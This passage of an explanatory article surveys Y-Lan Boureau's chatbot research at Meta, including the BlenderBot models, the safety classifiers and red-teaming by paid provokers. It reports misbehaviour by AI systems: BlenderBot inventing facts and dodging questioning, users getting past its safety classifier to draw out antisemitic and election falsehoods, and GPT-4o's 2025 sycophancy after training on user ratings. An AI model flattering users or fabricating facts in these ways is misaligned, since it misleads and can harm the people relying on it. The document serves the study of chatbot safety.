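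People who chatted with the models rated them out of 5. The highest-rated model, which was trained on all three skills and then on the blended conversations, scored 3.6 overall, while the single-skill models scored between 2.6 and 3.0. A system that used a separate program to pick one of the three single-skill models at each turn scored 3.5. That is too close to 3.6 to show which was better, but the system was more than three times the size of the highest-rated model.

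### The first BlenderBot

About ten days later the same group released BlenderBot, which put these pieces into a much larger model. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) describes three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Boureau was the eleventh of its twelve authors.

The team first trained the models to predict replies in 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned them on the three skill datasets and Blended Skill Talk. The models generated replies with beam search, which builds several possible replies side by side and keeps the most probable. Beam search tends to give short, dull answers, so the team also set a minimum reply length of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

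The team compared BlenderBot with Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot that Google had described earlier that year but not released. Judges read two conversations side by side, one with each bot, and said which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time and which sounded more human. The table gives the percentage who chose the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot over Meena.

| Version | Preferred to talk to | Sounds more human |
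|---|---|---|
| Reddit training only, with minimum length | 53 | 56 |
| Fine-tuned, no minimum length | 50 | 46 |
| Fine-tuned, with minimum length | 75 | 65 |

Neither ingredient was enough alone. A one-line rule about length turned a tie into a clear win, which suggests that the judges were partly rewarding effort, or the appearance of it. With the rule, BlenderBot's messages averaged 21 tokens, twice the length of Meena's. More parameters did not help. The largest model won only 67% of its comparisons with Meena on the first question.

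The comparison was somewhat uneven because Google had published only some of Meena's conversations, with toxic ones removed, and the people in them were Google employees, who knew which bot they were talking to. Still, *LEGOEval* (2021), which presents a toolkit for such tests, repeated the comparison and got similar results.

When judges compared BlenderBot's conversations with ones between two people, they preferred the bot 49% of the time. Roller and colleagues warned against taking this at face value, because the test conversations were short and shallow, and listed faults that such a test would miss:

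- The bot overused stock phrases. "Do you have" came up 110 times in 100 conversations, compared with 6 times in the same amount of human talk.
- It copied its partner. If a user had a dog, the bot was likely to have one too, and to love walking it.
- It sometimes contradicted itself, or asked about something the user had already told it.
- It made up facts when pressed, and often changed the subject before anyone could press it.
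- It could use only the last 128 tokens of a conversation, and remembered nothing from earlier ones.
- It claimed to understand a pun about hay, Harvard and horses, but its explanation showed that it did not.

The team tried to fix two of these. One attempt used unlikelihood training, which penalises a model for phrases it produces too often. Boureau had worked on this method in *Don't Say That!*, for which dblp lists her as fifth of seven authors. The training cut uses of "do you have" from 110 to 60, but judges found the bot no more engaging. The other attempt let the bot look things up in Wikipedia, and its share of wins against Meena fell from 75% to 61%. Roller and colleagues thought that chats beginning with "Hi!" seldom called for facts, and that the bot sometimes brought them in inappropriately.

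### BlenderBot 3 and its public release

BlenderBot 2, in 2021, added internet search and a long-term memory. BlenderBot 3 kept both, and Meta opened it to the public. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists Boureau sixteenth of 18 authors. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, nearly twenty times as many as the largest BlenderBot of 2020, and was built from OPT-175B, a general language model Meta already had. Two smaller versions had 3 billion and 30 billion parameters.

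A single network performed almost all the tasks, and a code at the start of its input specified which one. For each message, it first determined whether to search the internet and whether to consult its memory. To search, it wrote a query, sent it to the search engine Mojeek and copied a useful passage from the results. It then wrote its reply using that passage and any relevant memory. Afterwards it could store a short note, such as "I have a black cat." Users could click on a reply to see the search and the passage behind it.

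Search made the bot better informed but less engaging. In short chats, raters marked 46.4% of its messages as knowledgeable, compared with 14.7% for the first BlenderBot, and 88.1% as engaging, compared with 93.9%. The overall rating rose only from 4.32 to 4.45 out of 5. On questions about recent news, judges found its answers more up to date than those of OpenAI's InstructGPT in 82% of comparisons. They found the two about equally truthful, and InstructGPT slightly more sensible.

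Meta put the bot on a public website on 5 August 2022, for adults in the United States. Anyone could download the two smaller versions, while researchers had to apply for the largest. Meta mainly wanted to learn from users, who could give each message a thumbs up or down and say what was wrong with it. It planned to collect conversations, publish them with identifying details removed, and use them to train later versions, but the bot itself did not change as people talked to it.

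A separate model, called a safety classifier, checked each reply, and the bot changed the subject if the classifier labelled the reply unsafe. Shuster and colleagues acknowledged that users could still get past the classifier. Within days, reporters published conversations in which the bot repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and false claims about the 2020 US election, or criticised Facebook and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Joelle Pineau, a senior research manager at Meta, replied that the offensive answers were painful to see, but that building robust systems required public demonstrations.

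### What the deployment taught

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), on which Boureau was eleventh of thirteen authors, analysed the first three and a half months, during which the bot sent about 2.76 million messages in 227,637 conversations. Users marked 0.1% of its messages as inappropriate, while paid reviewers judged 1.1% of a sample to be inappropriate. At the reviewers' rate, the bot would have sent about 30,000 inappropriate messages, so it is not surprising that the reporters found some.

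The reviewers judged 83.1% of the bot's messages to be good, but only 66.3% of the users' messages. Much of that gap came from the roughly one quarter of conversations in which people were hostile or trying to provoke the bot. The users' ratings were not very reliable either. Reviewers thought that 53% of the messages users had marked as nonsensical were good.

This made it hard to learn from the data directly. In trials with the 3-billion-parameter version, training on everything the bot had said barely helped, and adding what the users had said made it worse. So the team used both users' and reviewers' judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether people would find a message good. The team then used it to label all the bot's messages, and trained the bot to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad ones. The share of replies that the reward model scored as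 good rose from 83.3% to 90.4%. This figure is somewhat circular, because the same model supplied the labels and the scores, but human ratings also improved. People rated 94.4% of replies from the full-sized new version, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

A companion paper by Morteza Behrooz and colleagues, *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023), lists Boureau tenth of eleven authors. It combines a user study with advice on designing such releases. It argues that a chatbot's interface affects the research as well as the user's experience, because the interface influences how people behave towards the bot and whether they give feedback. Restricting a release to a smaller group would not remove this problem.

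The BlenderBots are now of historical interest. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than four months after BlenderBot 3, and Meta turned to Llama, a new family of general language models. Llama was Meta's flagship by April 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

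## Chatbot safety, mental health and her present role, from 2020

The first version of BlenderBot had learned to converse from Reddit, and people could easily provoke it into offensive replies. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of preventing this without making the bot so evasive that it was dull to talk to. Boureau was the fourth of six authors. Jing Xu, listed first, and Emily Dinan, listed last, worked with her on several later safety papers.

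### Provoking the bot on purpose

Most earlier safety classifiers were trained on single messages between people, so they could miss a reply that is offensive only in context, such as "I agree" after a racist remark. The team therefore paid online workers to chat with several bots and try to provoke unsafe replies. The workers labelled each reply as they went, and three other people checked the labels. A message counted as unsafe if it would be out of place in a friendly conversation between people who had just met online.

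Workers often began by swearing, which existing classifiers already caught. When the team suggested open questions on sensitive subjects instead, the bots gave more unsafe replies, even though the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages. The team collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

The team used these conversations to train a new safety classifier and used it as a filter around the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. The classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's intended reply. If it labelled either one unsafe, the bot changed the subject, as BlenderBot 3 later did. The program picked the new subject at random from 1,087 topics judged safe, such as Cheetos.

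Anyone who downloads such a model can remove the filter, so the team also tried "baking in" safety. They used a classifier to find unsafe examples in the training conversations, replaced the reply in each with a change of subject, and trained the bot on the result. Deleting the unsafe examples would have been simpler, but the bot would not have learned to respond to hostile users, and these models tend to copy their input.

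Judges rated each version's replies to 180 provocative conversations. Other judges compared ordinary chats with each version to chats with the unprotected bot and chose the bot they would rather talk to. The topic filter in the table covers politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, sex and relationships. All figures are percentages.

| Version of BlenderBot | Safe replies when provoked | Preferred to the unprotected bot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
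|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 55.0 | does not apply | does not apply |
| Topic filter only | 73.3 | 37 | 8.0 |
| Baked-in safety | 75.6 | 46 | 0.0 |
| Filter trained on older data | 87.2 | 45 | 2.6 |
| Filter also trained on the provoked conversations | 94.4 | 47 | 0.3 |
| The same, plus topic filter | 96.6 | 51 | 4.8 |

Only the topic filter's 37% differs from an even split by more than chance would explain. The team concluded that a bot can be both safe and engaging. But in ordinary chat, the filter trained on provoked conversations was triggered so rarely that judges were comparing two almost identical bots.

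The safety figures are also a little flattering. The test conversations came from the same procedure as the new training data, which favours the classifier trained on that data. They were also fixed in advance, whereas a real user can keep trying until the chatbot says something unsafe. With 180 conversations, the gap between 94.4% and 96.6% is about four replies.

Baked-in safety scored 75.6%, below the 87.2% for a filter using the same classifier. In a separate automatic test on Reddit conversations, baked-in safety cut the share of replies that a classifier flagged from 10.0% to 0.9%, but the bot changed the subject in about two-thirds of its replies. Banning a list of offensive words cut the share only to 9.1%, because the model could still write offensive replies using harmless words. Training the bot to use fewer gendered words roughly halved how many it used and kept it just as engaging,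 but barely affected its safety when provoked.

The new filter still let some bad replies through. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, the bot said it lived in the United States and hated it there. When asked whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, it called this a tough question. Xu and colleagues pointed out that all their annotators were English speakers in the United States, and that majority votes can overlook what offends a minority. They asked, but did not answer, whether a failure rate of 3.4% under provocation was low enough to release a bot.

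### Three ways a chatbot can do harm

The next year, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, took up the question of release. Boureau was the sixth of seven authors, and Verena Rieser, of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, was the last. The paper distinguishes three problems:

- **The instigator effect.** The bot itself produces something harmful. The model case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company shut down in March 2016 after it posted hateful messages. What counts as harmful depends on the audience. Another bot read out a news story saying that Santa Claus was "definitely dead", which matters only if a child is listening.
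- **The yea-sayer effect.** The bot agrees with something harmful that the user has said, or otherwise responds badly to it. When a user claimed that women exaggerate their problems at work, Microsoft's Zo replied "Heck women:(". The paper also calls this the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot that turned users' own words back on them.
- **The impostor effect.** The bot gives unsafe advice on a matter that needs an expert. In one experiment, a person taking the opioid painkiller OxyContin asked Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that they could drink until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death.

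Cleaner training data can reduce the instigator effect. It helps much less with the other two, because the bot has to recognise what kind of situation it is in to avoid them.

For researchers deciding whether to release a model, Dinan and colleagues set out eight things to work through:

1. Intended use: what the release is for, and what else people might do with it.
2. Audience: who will use it, in which languages, and how well they understand its limits.
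3. Possible impact: the benefits and harms one can foresee. One suggested exercise is to ask how a science fiction author would turn the research into a dystopia.
4. Investigation: tests of how often those benefits and harms occur.
5. Wider viewpoints: advice from outside experts and from people whom the release may affect.
6. Policies: limits on access, such as a minimum age, a cap on users, or sharing the model only on request.
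7. Transparency: telling people that they are talking to a program, and what it does badly.
8. Feedback: a way to report problems, and a plan for acting on the reports.

They meant this as guidance that would block the release of useful research only in extreme circumstances. They give no formula for weighing benefits against harms. A companion bot might comfort millions of lonely people and harm a handful, and different ethical theories would lead to different judgments of it. They also imagine a bot that always tells people what they most want to hear, and ask whether governments should regulate it like a drug or leave the choice to users.

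Meta's release of BlenderBot 3 the following year was in line with several of these points, notably those on access and feedback.

### Tests that disagree

The paper came with a set of free tests. To test for the instigator effect, a program sends the bot four kinds of message, from friendly chat to deliberate provocation, and three automatic tools check the replies. For the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, at least one tool flagged 2.8% of replies to friendly messages and 28.3% of replies to openly offensive ones.

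The tools were not very accurate. On 500 messages that people had labelled, a list of offensive words found only 7% of the unsafe ones. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, found 35%, and FAIR's own safety classifier found 49%. That classifier also raised false alarms, including one over a BlenderBot reply about preferring whiskey to wine.

The yea-sayer test worked less well. It gives the bot 510 insulting generalisations about social groups and is meant to detect whether the bot agrees. BlenderBot agreed 63% of the time when agreement was measured by the positive tone of the reply, 6% when it was measured by the absence of words like "not", and 25% when it was measured by a safety classifier. The second measure can miss agreement. DialoGPT, a Microsoft model, often began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and then agreed with the insult, but the "don't" meant that the reply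 wasn't counted as agreement.

Small changes in wording also changed the answers. BlenderBot replied "I know, right?" to the statement that women are usually foolish, but disagreed when the user said "I think women are foolish". Three authors then labelled 75 replies by hand. They largely agreed on which replies affirmed the insult, but decided that affirmation was the wrong thing to measure, because a bot that says it doesn't understand affirms nothing but may still be giving a poor answer to a bigoted remark.

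The team had no test for the impostor effect because they knew of no open tool for detecting medical questions or mentions of self-harm in conversations with a bot. They recommended building one and having experts write the replies.

Dinan and colleagues acknowledged other limits. The tests cover only English and mostly reflect how people in the United States judge it. Some toxicity detectors are up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by others, and the word list includes terms that gay people use about themselves. Passing the tests also does not prove that a chatbot has no faults. The same seven authors published *SafetyKit*, a follow-up on measuring safety, in 2022.

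The yea-sayer problem returned on a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too agreeable. The company said the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people tend to reward agreement. The 2021 test would probably have missed this because it covers insults to social groups, not a user's own plans or beliefs.

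### Complaints, confidence and trolls

Three smaller projects dealt with what happens when a bot gets something wrong. For *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) collected 7,881 conversations in which someone says something unsafe, another person objects, and the first responds graciously. After training on these conversations, BlenderBot apologized in about 90% of its responses to complaints, up from 19.2%. The bot did not learn from the complaints, so it could promise to reflect on a remark and later repeat it.

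Sabrina Mielke of Johns Hopkins University worked with Szlam and colleagues on *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020). They trained a second model to estimate whether BlenderBot's answer to a trivia question was right, then had the bot add phrases like "I'm not sure, but" when it probably wasn't. The share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793, and overall accuracy stayed at about 5%.

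A bot that learns from its users also needs protection from those who deliberately mislead it. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), by Da Ju, Xu, Boureau and Jason Weston, simulates training a safety classifier when half the people labeling the data are trolls. The classifier's error rate was 31% with the trolls' data included and 8% with all of it removed, so 8% is the best result that a method for detecting trolls could achieve in that test.

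### Recognising unhelpful thoughts

In 2023 Boureau co-wrote *Training Models to Generate, Recognize, and Reframe Unhelpful Thoughts*, which is closer to her earlier work on self-control. She is the last of six authors, after Mounica Maddela, Megan Ung, Xu, Andrea Madotto and Heather Foran, according to dblp. The paper draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to notice distorted thought patterns and find a more helpful way to see the situation. Someone who fails one exam might think "I will never get a degree", which treats a single failure as a rule. They might reframe this as "That exam went badly, but I can get help before the next one."

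People get better at reframing unhelpful thoughts with practice, but self-help books offer only a limited number of examples, and many won't resemble the reader's own life. The team asked online workers to write thoughts that a described character might have, each showing one of ten unhelpful patterns, and then to reframe them. The dataset has about 10,000 thoughts and 27,000 reframed versions.

The team used it to test whether language models could write such thoughts, identify the pattern in them and reframe them. They found that existing models could produce plenty of practice material suited to a particular person, with little or no extra training. They judged the quality of the text but did not test whether practising with it makes anyone feel better.

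In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial that measured the effects on people of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained to give therapy. The participants were 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among users with depression, compared with 2.6 points among similar people on a waiting list. The difference is substantial, but a waiting list is a weak comparison, and the researchers were monitoring the conversations for safety. The result is therefore weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots that people use for support without supervision.

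### Joint views and present role

These safety papers do not separate Boureau's views from those of her co-authors. In the 2020 paper, she and five colleagues defended releasing imperfect models to other researchers, arguing that the field could not fix safety problems without reproducible research. In the 2021 paper, she and six colleagues argued that safety should mean being able to adapt to new threats and changing values, because nobody can remove every risk in advance.

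Her present role is unconfirmed. The latest dated record of her affiliation is her dblp page of 21 June 2024, which lists her at Facebook AI Research in New York. She may already have left by then, because the newest papers on the page are from 2023 and it gives no date for when the affiliation was last checked.
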